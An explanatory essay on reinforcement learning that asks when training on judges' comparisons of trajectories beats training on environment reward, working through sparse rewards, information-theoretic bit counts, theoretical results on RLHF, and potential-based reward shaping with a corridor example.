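# Why learning from trajectory comparisons can beat learning from environment reward, and when it does not

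## Sparse reward, trajectory comparisons and the claim under test

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by attempting it and receiving a numerical reward for what it does. The reward usually comes from the task itself, such as a game's score, the distance a simulated robot has walked, or a 1 when a piece of code passes its test. Researchers can instead show a judge two stretches of the agent's behaviour, ask which is better, train a model to predict the answers, and use that model's output as the reward. This method is mainly meant for tasks for which nobody can write down a reward, but in experiments published in 2017 it also beat the ordinary method on a few tasks that already had one. The usual explanation is that a comparison is more informative than a reward that is nearly always zero. That may be true in general or only for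 some judges and tasks.

### Learning from the environment's reward

At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The environment reward is the number that the task itself returns. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A trajectory is one complete attempt, with all its observations and actions in order.

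The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. Without discounting, it may have none. Murphy analyses a world of five positions in a row, with a reward of 1 at one end and no time limit. At γ = 1, a step from the middle position away from the goal is worth as much as a step towards it, because the agent can always turn round. At γ = 0.9, the step towards the goal is worth 0.9 and the step away is worth 0.73.

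The agent does not know these values, so it has to learn from its own attempts. In policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, the agent makes a batch of attempts, and the algorithm computes the returns and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more probable.

A longer corridor has positions numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts at 0 and has ten moves. Each move goes left or right (a left move at 0 leaves the agent where it is), and at first the agent picks between them at random. Reaching position 10 earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The agent succeeds only if all ten moves go right, which happens once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. Until the first success, every attempt returns zero, whether it ends at position 9 or never leaves position 0, so a policy gradient computed from these returns is also zero. The chance of a thousand attempts without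 a success is about 38%.

This is a sparse reward, meaning an environment reward that is the same, usually zero, for almost everything the agent does early in training. The same reward becomes frequent once an agent has learned to go right nine times in ten, because it then reaches the end in about 35% of its attempts. Length also matters, because the number of possible behaviours often grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory, as Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If we double the corridor length and the number of moves, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts.

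This example involves two problems. One is exploration, which means trying unfamiliar actions to find out what they lead to. The other is credit assignment, which means working out which actions in a trajectory caused its result. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) use the first success to distinguish them. The agent needs exploration to reach that success and later ones, and credit assignment to learn from them. In the corridor, credit assignment is easy because every move in a successful attempt was necessary. If the agent has twelve moves, though, a successful attempt can include a wrong turn. The reward of 1 then reinforces the wrong turn along with the moves that made up for it, and only the average over many successes will separate them. Pignatelli and colleagues add that standard algorithms often struggle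 to learn from a handful of isolated successes, and that nobody knows the minimum rate of success an algorithm needs.

They also rightly complain that the literature confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. Suppose the corridor gave one reward, after the tenth move, equal to a tenth of the position the agent had reached. That would be an outcome reward, one number for a whole trajectory, and it would arrive as late as before. But it would vary between attempts from the first batch, so the agent would no longer depend on a lucky run of ten. This would mostly remove the exploration problem but leave the credit assignment problem. Some of the evidence about comparisons concerns sparse rewards and some delayed ones, and a method that solves one problem may not solve the other.

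### Learning from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the loop that became standard. Its three parts run at the same time.

1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to raise the total predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of short stretches, or segments, from the agent's recent trajectories and shows them to a judge as video clips. The judge picks one, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the system discards the pair.
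3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict all the judgements collected so far. Its input is an observation and an action, and its output is a number. That number is the predicted reward in part 1.

The environment still supplies the observations, but the experimenters use its reward only to evaluate the agent, not to train it.

The judge speaks about segments and the reward model produces a number for each step, so something has to connect them. The connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write R(A) for the predicted reward summed over all the steps of segment A, and R(B) likewise. Then the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is

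P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. To fit the reward model, the training procedure minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −μ log P(A over B) − (1 − μ) log P(B over A)

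where μ is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose that in the corridor the reward model gives 0.75 for a move to the right and 0 for a move to the left. Segment A contains three moves right and one left, so R(A) = 2.25. Segment B contains one right and three left, so R(B) = 0.75. The difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 0.82. If the judge chose A, the loss is 0.20, and training widens the gap a little. If the judge chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the gap the other way about four and a half times as strongly. If the judge called them equal, the loss is 0.95, and training still changes the model by drawing the two sums together, which lowers the loss to 0.69 if they meet. Christiano and colleagues report that ties remain useful so long as they are not too common.

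*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the logistic curve from a model of a noisy judge. The judge perceives the reward of each option plus some random noise, and picks the option with the higher perceived reward. If the noise on each option is independent and follows a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of each choice follows the logistic formula exactly. Such a judge chooses almost at random when the two rewards are nearly equal and almost never errs when they are far apart. Real people also err on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 0.82 above to 0.79.

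Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. As Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Zeng and colleagues also note that several reward functions generally fit the judgements equally well, unless someone fixes the reward of one reference action in advance. But in a task where an attempt can end early, a constant bonus on every step rewards dragging the attempt out. Christiano and colleagues set the level and scale by rescaling the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

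A single comparison cannot determine how a segment's total reward divides among its steps, though many overlapping comparisons can. A total of 2.25 for segment A could mean 0.75 for each move to the right, or 2.25 for the last move and nothing for the others. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, lists tracing a preference between trajectories back to the relevant states and actions as a general challenge. Credit assignment is therefore still necessary, but part of it moves from training the policy to training the reward model, which is done by supervised learning on a set of labelled pairs.

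The results depend heavily on what the judge knows, which none of this specifies. A person who watches two failed attempts in the corridor can see that one reached position 7 and the other position 3, and will prefer the first. Researchers often replace the person with a simulated judge, a program that adds up the environment reward in each clip and picks the larger total. Both failed attempts total zero, so the program records a tie. The formula, the loss and the reward model are the same in both cases, so if learning from the person's answers is faster, the first explanation to check is the person's knowledge of the corridor.

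### Whole trajectories and segments

In learning from trajectory comparisons, a judge can compare whole trajectories or segments of them, and the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds, while earlier work by Akrour and colleagues used whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

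Comparing short segments makes it easier to identify which moves deserve credit. If the judge prefers one two-move clip to another, the reason should lie in those four moves, whereas a comparison of two complete attempts in the corridor covers twenty. But unlike whole trajectories, segments usually begin in different places, which can make the comparison ambiguous. Suppose one clip shows the agent stepping left from position 8 and another shows it stepping right from position 2. A judge who rates the situation will prefer the first, while a judge who rates the decision will prefer the second. The instruction "which is better?" leaves this choice open, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses sums of reward in either case. A segment can also end before the consequences of an action appear.

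With language models, by contrast, Lambert explains that the judge compares two complete responses to the same prompt, and the reward model normally gives each response one score. Because both responses start from the same prompt, there is no ambiguity about situations and decisions. But the learned reward is an outcome reward, so it doesn't identify which words led to the score. An advantage that depends on a separate reward for each step, as in the 2017 set-up, may therefore not carry over to language models, even though the loss function is the same.

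### What the claim says

The claim has been worded in several ways. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, reported that feedback sometimes does better than the normal reward, "because the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward". Shaping a reward means adding reward for progress so that the agent learns the task sooner. Lambert's textbook states the claim more loosely, saying that in some domains, having humans choose between trajectories can be more effective than direct interaction with the environment. That wording needs correcting, because the agents interacted with the environment throughout, and people compared segments of trajectories, not whole ones.

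A testable version of the claim is that, on some tasks, an agent trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons earns more environment reward than an agent trained on the environment reward itself. Both agents must use the same learning algorithm and the same number of environment steps. Both are scored by the environment reward because comparisons can also teach a different task. For example, OpenAI trained an agent in the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars, although the game awards points for passing them. That agent learned from comparisons what its trainers wanted, but its game score would not have shown whether it had succeeded.

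OpenAI attributes the advantage to a human shaping the reward, while the popular explanation is that comparisons carry more information than a sparse reward. OpenAI's explanation cannot apply when a simulated judge makes the comparisons, because no human is shaping the reward, but the popular one still could. A third possible explanation is that the fitted reward is easier to learn from than the original, regardless of what the judge knows, because it gives different values to attempts that all get zero from the environment. A fourth is that the reward model adds its own knowledge, as a pretrained language model does.

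"Faster" in the version above means in fewer environment steps, which is the right measure when steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot. It is less obviously right in a simulator that can run continuously, where human hours may matter more. When a usable environment reward already exists, training on it takes no further human time, so even a few hundred comparisons are slower by that measure. When the reward has yet to be written, comparisons can take less human time. OpenAI's staff spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated backflip, but less than an hour giving the roughly 900 judgements that taught an agent the backflip through comparisons. That agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

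Computation is a third unit, and the reward model adds to it because the system has to train another network and run it on every step. Christiano and colleagues estimate that one of their Atari runs cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They also write that a reward model cuts human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude, compared with having a person supply the reward directly throughout training. That figure doesn't show whether the agent needs fewer environment steps than it would with the environment reward.

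Theory gives good reason to doubt the popular explanation even before looking at experiments. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper, studies agents that learn from comparisons of whole trajectories under the Bradley-Terry model, and classes those comparisons as weaker feedback than outcome rewards. In that model, the judge's answer is a noisy function of the two trajectories' outcome rewards, so anyone with the rewards could generate the comparisons, but the comparisons aren't enough to recover the rewards in full.

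## Theory: how much information comparisons and rewards carry

The popular explanation is about how much information a comparison carries. The corridor from the previous section is small enough that we can count this information in bits. Comparisons carry about 45 times as many bits as rewards there, but only when the judge knows something about the corridor that the reward does not reveal.

### Counting bits in the corridor

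Learning that an event of probability p has happened conveys log₂(1/p) bits. That is 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads, and 10 bits for something that happens once in 1,024 times. The entropy of a signal is the average of this quantity over all the values the signal can take:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) interprets entropy as the expected number of bits needed to identify the value of a random variable. A reward or comparison can't convey more information about anything than its own entropy.

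An untrained agent reaches the end of the corridor once in 1,024 attempts. A success conveys 10 bits, exactly enough to identify one sequence of ten left-or-right moves. A failure conveys about 0.0014 bits, because the agent was almost certain to fail. The average is 0.0112 bits per attempt, or 0.0223 bits for two attempts.

A simulated judge that compares two attempts by their environment reward, with ties allowed, finds a winner in about one of every 512 pairs and records a tie in the rest. The entropy of its answer is about 0.0223 bits, the same as for the two rewards, so replacing the rewards with comparisons gains no information. The entropy of the comparison is in fact very slightly lower, because a tie doesn't show whether both attempts failed or both succeeded.

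A person who watches the same two attempts can see which one got further. If the person must pick one, the answer carries up to 1 bit, about 45 times as much as the two rewards. About 18% of random pairs end at the same position. If the person may call these pairs ties, the answer carries about 1.5 bits.

The factor of 45 applies to an untrained agent. The same count for agents that succeed more often looks like this:

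| Chance of success | Two environment rewards (bits) | Simulated judge, ties allowed (bits) | Any judge who must pick one (maximum, bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.0223 | 0.0223 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.162 | 0.160 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 35% | 1.87 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

When the agent's success rate is between about 11% and 89%, two rewards carry more information than the best possible two-way answer. At 50% they carry twice as much, and a simulated judge's comparison loses a quarter of the information in the two rewards. So even a knowledgeable judge should no longer have an advantage in raw bits once the agent starts to succeed regularly.

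Real judges also provide less than 1 bit per comparison, because part of every answer is noise. In the Bradley-Terry model, a judge comparing two attempts whose rewards differ by 1.5 picks the better one 82% of the time. If the agent had no idea which was better, the answer has 1 bit of entropy, but about 0.7 bits of that come from the judge's randomness and only 0.3 bits are information about which attempt is better. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the information drops to about 0.25 bits. When the two attempts are nearly identical, the answer is practically a coin toss, which has 1 bit of entropy but carries no information about the reward.

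This becomes a practical problem late in training, when the policy is nearly deterministic and its attempts become similar. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, therefore pair an attempt by the latest policy with one by an older policy, whereas Christiano and colleagues drew both attempts from the same policy.

Answers also repeat information. In the corridor, every answer the person gives reflects the same fact, that further right is better. Once the reward model has learned this, it can predict the next answer, which then adds nothing new. To save questions, Wu and Sun's algorithm draws pairs of reward models at random from its current distribution over them, measures how much they disagree about two attempts, and requests a comparison only if the expected disagreement exceeds a threshold. This matters because human answers are scarce.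 Ibarz and colleagues (2018) put the supply at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

### Labels computed from the reward

The simulated judge's failure to add anything is an instance of a general theorem, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which observing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, on average. Lu and colleagues state the theorem as follows. If X and Z are independent once we know Y, then

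I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

Here X is what the agent has to learn about the task, Y is the two attempts with their rewards, and Z is the judge's label. If a program computes the label from the rewards, with or without random errors, the label can't contain any information about the task that isn't already in Y.

Labeling more pairs does not remove this limit. A simulated judge could label all 4,950 pairs from a hundred attempts, but those labels all follow from the hundred rewards, which in the corridor carry 1.1 bits in total. Fitting a reward model does not remove the limit either. If the model starts from random weights, everything it contains about the task came from the labels and from observations the agent already had.

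Any gain in information must therefore come from the judge's knowledge or from information already in the reward model before it is trained on labels. A person who has never played a particular game still knows that pits are dangerous and that keys open doors. A pretrained language model contains some of the same knowledge, whether it is used as the judge or as the starting point for the reward model.

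The theorem compares the labels with the particular rewards from which the program computed them, which may differ from the rewards an agent receives in an experiment. For example, if the program adds up per-step rewards while the agent trained on environment reward receives only a total at the end, the program has information that the agent lacks, and its labels may well help. The theorem also limits only the amount of information, so a learned reward could still speed up training by putting the same information into a form that is easier to learn from, as reward shaping does.

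### Turning comparisons back into rewards

The data-processing inequality shows that comparisons computed from rewards can't be more informative than the rewards, but it leaves open how much worse they are. Under certain assumptions they are hardly worse at all. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove this with a procedure that converts comparisons back into rewards. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

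The procedure sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the judge. The algorithm requests a reward for each trajectory, as it would from an environment, and the procedure supplies one as follows.

1. Before training, it starts with a list of every reward function that might be the true one. It also runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory as a fixed reference.
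2. When a request comes in, it checks whether the remaining candidates agree, to within a set tolerance, on how much better or worse the new trajectory is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without asking the judge.
3. If they disagree, the judge compares the trajectory with the reference many times, and the procedure records how often the trajectory wins.
4. It turns that share into a reward by running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards. If the trajectory wins 82% of the time, for example, it is worth about 1.5 more than the reference.
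5. It removes the candidates that fit the collected rewards badly, and returns the new reward.

Suppose the learning algorithm needs C attempts to find a nearly optimal policy from the true rewards, and tolerates small errors in them. Wang and colleagues prove that with this procedure it needs the same C attempts when it learns from comparisons. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions for the judge is at most of the order of

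d² / (α² g²)

Here d measures the complexity of the list of candidates, roughly as the number of mistakes a learner can make before identifying the right one. α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into probabilities, and g is the error the algorithm tolerates. C does not appear in the formula, so the agent can make millions of attempts while the judge answers only enough questions to learn the reward.

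Wang and colleagues compare this with two simpler schemes. Asking the judge about every attempt would require a number of questions proportional to C. Fitting a complete reward model before training would require trajectories that cover the environment. Unless someone already has them, collecting them is an exploration problem at least as hard as the original task, whereas in their procedure the learning algorithm does the exploring.

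However, this does not make the task easier, because the algorithm still receives the original reward, shifted by a constant and slightly inaccurate. In the corridor, the ten right moves get one value and everything else gets a lower one, so the agent still has to find those ten moves by luck. The theorem shows that learning from comparisons can work with about as many attempts as learning from reward, but it gives no reason to expect fewer.

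The number of questions can also be very large. The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is smallest where the difference in reward is largest, and Wu and Sun give the inverse of the smallest slope as 2 + eᴴ + e⁻ᴴ, where H is the largest possible difference. This inverse is about 5 for H = 1 and about 22,000 for H = 10, and the bound on the number of questions contains its square. It is so large at H = 10 because a judge who prefers one trajectory 99.995% of the time gives almost no sign of how much better it is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth and conjecture that a more local measure of the slope would reduce it.

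I have a doubt about step 3. The proof needs fresh randomness each time a question is asked, but a person who answers the same question twice will usually give the same answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about extending their method to rankings of many trajectories.

The method needs that randomness because a perfectly consistent judge reveals only which outcome is better, not by how much. Wang and colleagues construct a task with three outcomes, in which the judge always prefers the best to the middle one and the middle one to the worst. The agent can take the middle outcome for certain, or a gamble with even chances of the best and the worst. If the outcomes are worth 0.5, 0 and −1, the gamble is worth −0.25 on average, and the agent should refuse it. If they are worth 1, 0 and −0.5, the gamble is worth 0.25, and the agent should accept it. The judge gives the same answers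 in both cases, so the agent cannot learn which choice is right from any number of comparisons. With a noisy judge, the agent could distinguish the cases by how often the judge prefers the best outcome to the middle one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this happens 62% of the time if the best outcome is worth 0.5, and 73% of the time if it is worth 1.

The agent must also know the shape of the noise. Suppose the best outcome beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry curve fits these figures with values of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but a curve made of straight pieces fits them with values of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Offer the agent a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. The Bradley-Terry values favour refusing it and the other values favour accepting. (The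 paper prints the two chances the other way round, which makes refusing correct in both cases and spoils the example.)

A simulated judge that always picks the larger total reward is perfectly consistent, so its choices reveal the order of the totals but not their magnitudes. In the corridor, every move has a certain result, so the order of the trajectories is enough to identify the best one. Magnitudes matter when actions have chance outcomes. Comparing segments can recover some information about magnitudes, since a clip with two small rewards may beat a clip with one larger reward.

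Comparisons can also express preferences that no reward function can reproduce, such as a cycle in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For people with such preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Allowing cycles may help in learning what people want, but it doesn't help raise a game score, because the score already puts all trajectories in a single order.

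### Rewards at the end and rewards at every step

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* also finds that comparisons and outcome rewards are similarly efficient, but with a different argument. The number of attempts its algorithm needs depends on the task's coverability, which measures how widely the situations that different policies reach are spread. The bound for comparisons has the same form as the bound for outcome rewards, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how noisy the judge is. The proof contains a factor of 4e^(2β)/β², where β is larger for a more consistent judge, and this factor is never below about 30. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, but comparisons could still need considerably more attempts in practice, despite what the paper calls "equivalent statistical efficiency".

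The paper also proves that outcome rewards can be far worse than per-step rewards, which matters more for the claim under test. The proof uses a task with two steps and a hidden direction v in a space of d dimensions. At the first step the agent chooses a direction a from a long list that includes v. All the directions have length 1, so the inner product ⟨a, v⟩ is 1 if the agent has chosen v and smaller otherwise. The average rewards are

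step 1: ⅓ (1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + max(0, ⟨a, v⟩ − b))

step 2: ⅓ (1 − ⟨a, v⟩)

where the threshold b is high enough that only v exceeds it. The reward at step 2 falls steadily as a gets closer to v. An agent that sees it can therefore tell how close each guess was, and can work out v in a number of attempts of the order of d². But when we add the two rewards together, the ⟨a, v⟩ terms cancel. The total is ⅔ for every direction except v, for which it is slightly higher. An agent that sees only the total has to try the directions more or less one by one, and the length of the list grows exponentially with d. For d = 100, the list can contain about 640 million directions, while d² is 10,000.

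This total behaves like a sparse reward, but the task is easy for a learner that sees the two rewards separately. This is consistent with the parity the paper proves elsewhere, because each direction leads to a different situation at step 2, so coverability is also very large.

Whether comparisons help depends on when the environment reward arrives. If it arrives only at the end, as with a passed test, the agent already has the harder problem of learning without feedback on each step, and comparisons computed from the final result don't make it easier. But a judge who can see how well each step went may supply this feedback, which in the worst case saves exponentially many attempts.

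If the environment gives a reward at every step, as a game does when its score rises with each coin, using comparisons instead can make learning harder. Comparing whole trajectories discards the division into steps, which in the two-step task would turn an easy problem into a practically impossible one. Comparing short segments avoids much of this loss, since a judge who saw two clips of step 2 alone could show which direction was closer to v. Comparisons are therefore most likely to help when the reward comes only at the end and the judge understands the steps. They are least likely to help when there is a reward at every step and the judge compares only the totals of whole trajectories.

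The usual arrangement, where the system first fits a reward model and then trains the policy on it, carries a further risk. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives a small counterexample with outcome rewards. Every attempt earns 0.20 at the first step, then 0.20 if the agent chooses action 1 or 0.19 if it chooses action 2. A mistaken reward model predicts 0 at the first step, then 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2. The true rewards and the mistaken model both give a total of 0.39 for any attempt that ends with action 2, so an agent that has only tried action 2 can't detect the mistake. Because the mistaken model rates action 2 higher, the agent keeps choosing it, never collects the result that would correct the model, and permanently loses 0.01 per attempt. The paper's algorithm avoids this problem by choosing the reward model and the value estimates together, with a bias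 towards optimistic ones. An agent that sometimes tried action 1 at random would also avoid it.

### Bits per episode in language models

A similar count has led to a debate about language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares the information available in the two stages. During next-token prediction, each token can teach the model up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of the training. During reinforcement learning, a whole pass-or-fail attempt yields at most 1 bit, and it reaches that maximum only if the model succeeds half the time. An attempt may take more than 10,000 tokens on a hard maths problem, or more than a million on a long software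 task. The essay estimates that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a software library for training language models, repeats an estimate that reinforcement learning provides roughly 1 bit of information per episode. It concludes from this estimate that reinforcement learning needs to adjust relatively few parameters.

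Reinforcement learning has greatly improved these models' mathematics and programming despite supplying few bits, so the number of bits alone does not decide how well a method works. Oxford AIGI acknowledges this, and notes that its figures are ceilings on what a model could learn. It also grants that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is. Most of the bits in next-token prediction concern wording of that sort. Oxford AIGI guesses that the shortage of bits limits how broadly a model improves, and has less effect on the tasks it trains on.

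Experiments support the view that a few relevant bits can be enough. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters by using reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters, which occupy 208 bits. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

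Those 208 bits measure the change to the model, which had already learned arithmetic and English in pretraining. In the corridor, 10 bits would specify the whole solution, but an untrained agent has to succeed by chance to get them. How fast an agent learns therefore depends on how much it still has to learn, how many bits it receives, and whether those bits are relevant to what it has left to learn.

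This weakens the popular explanation, which relies only on the number of bits. Suppose a language model passes a test half the time. The test results for two responses then carry 2 bits about success. A judge choosing between the same two responses supplies at most 1 bit, which may concern style rather than correctness. If the model almost never passes, the test results carry almost no information, and a judge who can recognise the better of two failures can provide more. Such a judge is in effect giving partial credit. Oxford AIGI suggests partial credit as a way to get more than 1 bit from an attempt, but doubts that a model could use more than a few bits.

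### Bits about the reward and bits about the best policy

Bits from a judge can be irrelevant too, even when they are accurate. Lu and colleagues stress that a reinforcement learning agent uses information to obtain reward, so it has to weigh how useful a particular bit is against what it takes to get it. In 2021, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues applied this idea to choosing which questions to ask a judge, in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*.

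In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot has only four moves, and walls block some of the paths, so only two routes could be the best. Both routes collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot can choose between them by asking only about the apple and the corn. To learn the person's tastes in full, it would have to ask about all four foods.

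The general method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It samples several and finds a good policy for each. From these policies it picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, then poses the question expected to give the most information about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of behaviour in place of a person. After 20 questions, they measured how far the resulting policy fell short of one trained on the true reward. For a swimming robot, the shortfall was 2.4 with their method, 11.8 with questions chosen at random, and 13.3 with the questions that were most informative about the reward function. For a four-legged robot, the shortfalls were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Maximising information about the reward was thus no better than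 asking at random. Their method produced much better policies, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

The advantage was less consistent when the program compared clips instead of rating them. With 1,400 comparisons on each of eight standard simulated-robot tasks, the method learned faster on average than choosing questions at random, but it did worse on a few tasks and took about four times as long to run.

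These results help explain why a single comparison in the first corridor can help the agent so much. If the judge prefers an attempt that reached position 7 to one that reached position 3, the agent still doesn't know where the reward is or how large it is. But it has good evidence about which way to go, and the best policy depends only on that direction. The drawback, as Lindner and colleagues point out, is that a reward model trained to find a good policy in one environment may not generalise to others. If someone moved a wall and opened a route to the pear, the robot would have to go back to the person and ask.

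## Theory: how a learned reward can make a task easier to learn

The data-processing inequality limits how much information a learned reward can carry, but not how easily an agent can learn from it. Two rewards can have the same optimal policies but differ greatly in how long an agent takes to find them. The best-understood way to make a reward easier to learn from is to add a bonus for progress and a penalty for setbacks.

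### Paying for progress without changing the task

Careless payments do change the task. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball, and may learn to touch it and step away over and over instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give each state s (each situation the agent can be in) a number Φ(s), called its potential. Then add to the reward for a move from s to s′ the amount

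F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose touching the ball has potential 1 and being away from it has potential 0. Moving to touch the ball gives a reward of γ. Stepping away gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −γ because it comes one step later. The two rewards cancel, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop.

The same cancellation happens along every trajectory. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools, gives the short proof. Discounted back to the start, the added terms are

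(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices can't affect where it starts, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: a bonus without this form will change the best policy in some environment. The potential can change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, so a system may learn it alongside the policy.

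*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes these theorems as safety guarantees. They imply nothing about how fast the agent learns. A potential that rises in the wrong direction is as safe as a good one, but the agent will first have to find out that it is wrong.

### The corridor with an ideal potential

Ng and colleagues suggested one potential in particular, the optimal value function V*(s), which is the expected return from s if the agent acts perfectly from then on. With this choice, the new reward for a move is

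r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

The first two terms, averaged over the action's random outcomes, equal Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. The new reward is therefore Q*(s, a) − V*(s) on average, which is called the optimal advantage and written adv(s, a) below. It is zero for the best action and negative for the rest, and its size is how much expected future reward the action loses compared with the best one.

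For example, if the corridor has no ten-move limit, an attempt lasts until the agent reaches position 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the last move, position 9 is worth 1, position 8 is worth 0.9, and position 5 is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656. A step right from 5 leads to position 6, worth 0.729, and earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0. A step left leads to position 4, worth 0.590, and earns 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.656 = −0.125.

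| Position | Optimal value | Reward for a step right | Reward for a step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.387 | 0 | −0.039 |
| 2 | 0.478 | 0 | −0.091 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.190 |

The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the immediate reward shows which move is better. If it tries left first at every position and then goes right, it reaches the end in 29 moves and by then knows the best move everywhere. With the original reward, a random walk takes 110 moves on average to reach the end for the first time. By then, the basic form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, has learned only about the final move, because it passes value back one step at a time.

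However, calculating V* requires solving the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) makes this point about potentials in general, noting that distance to the goal works very well in simple grid worlds but requires knowing where the goal is, and that most tasks have no such simple measure.

A much cruder potential also works in the corridor. For example, Φ can be a tenth of the position number, and zero at the end. A step right from position 5 then earns 0.04 and a step left earns −0.14, and right earns more than left at every other position too. Choosing this potential requires knowing only which way to go, not the size of the reward or the discount factor. A person conveys which way to go by preferring the attempt that got further. OpenAI's explanation in 2017 was that human judges shape the reward in this way.

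### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Comparisons could even produce the ideal reward directly, if people judge segments in a particular way. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used assumes that the judge adds up the reward inside each segment, a sum known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how much the decisions in a segment cost compared with acting perfectly. If every move has a certain result, and without discounting, this is

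regret = V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end))

More generally, regret is the sum of adv(s, a) over the segment with the sign reversed. The regret model keeps the logistic curve but applies it to regret instead of reward:

P(A over B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A))

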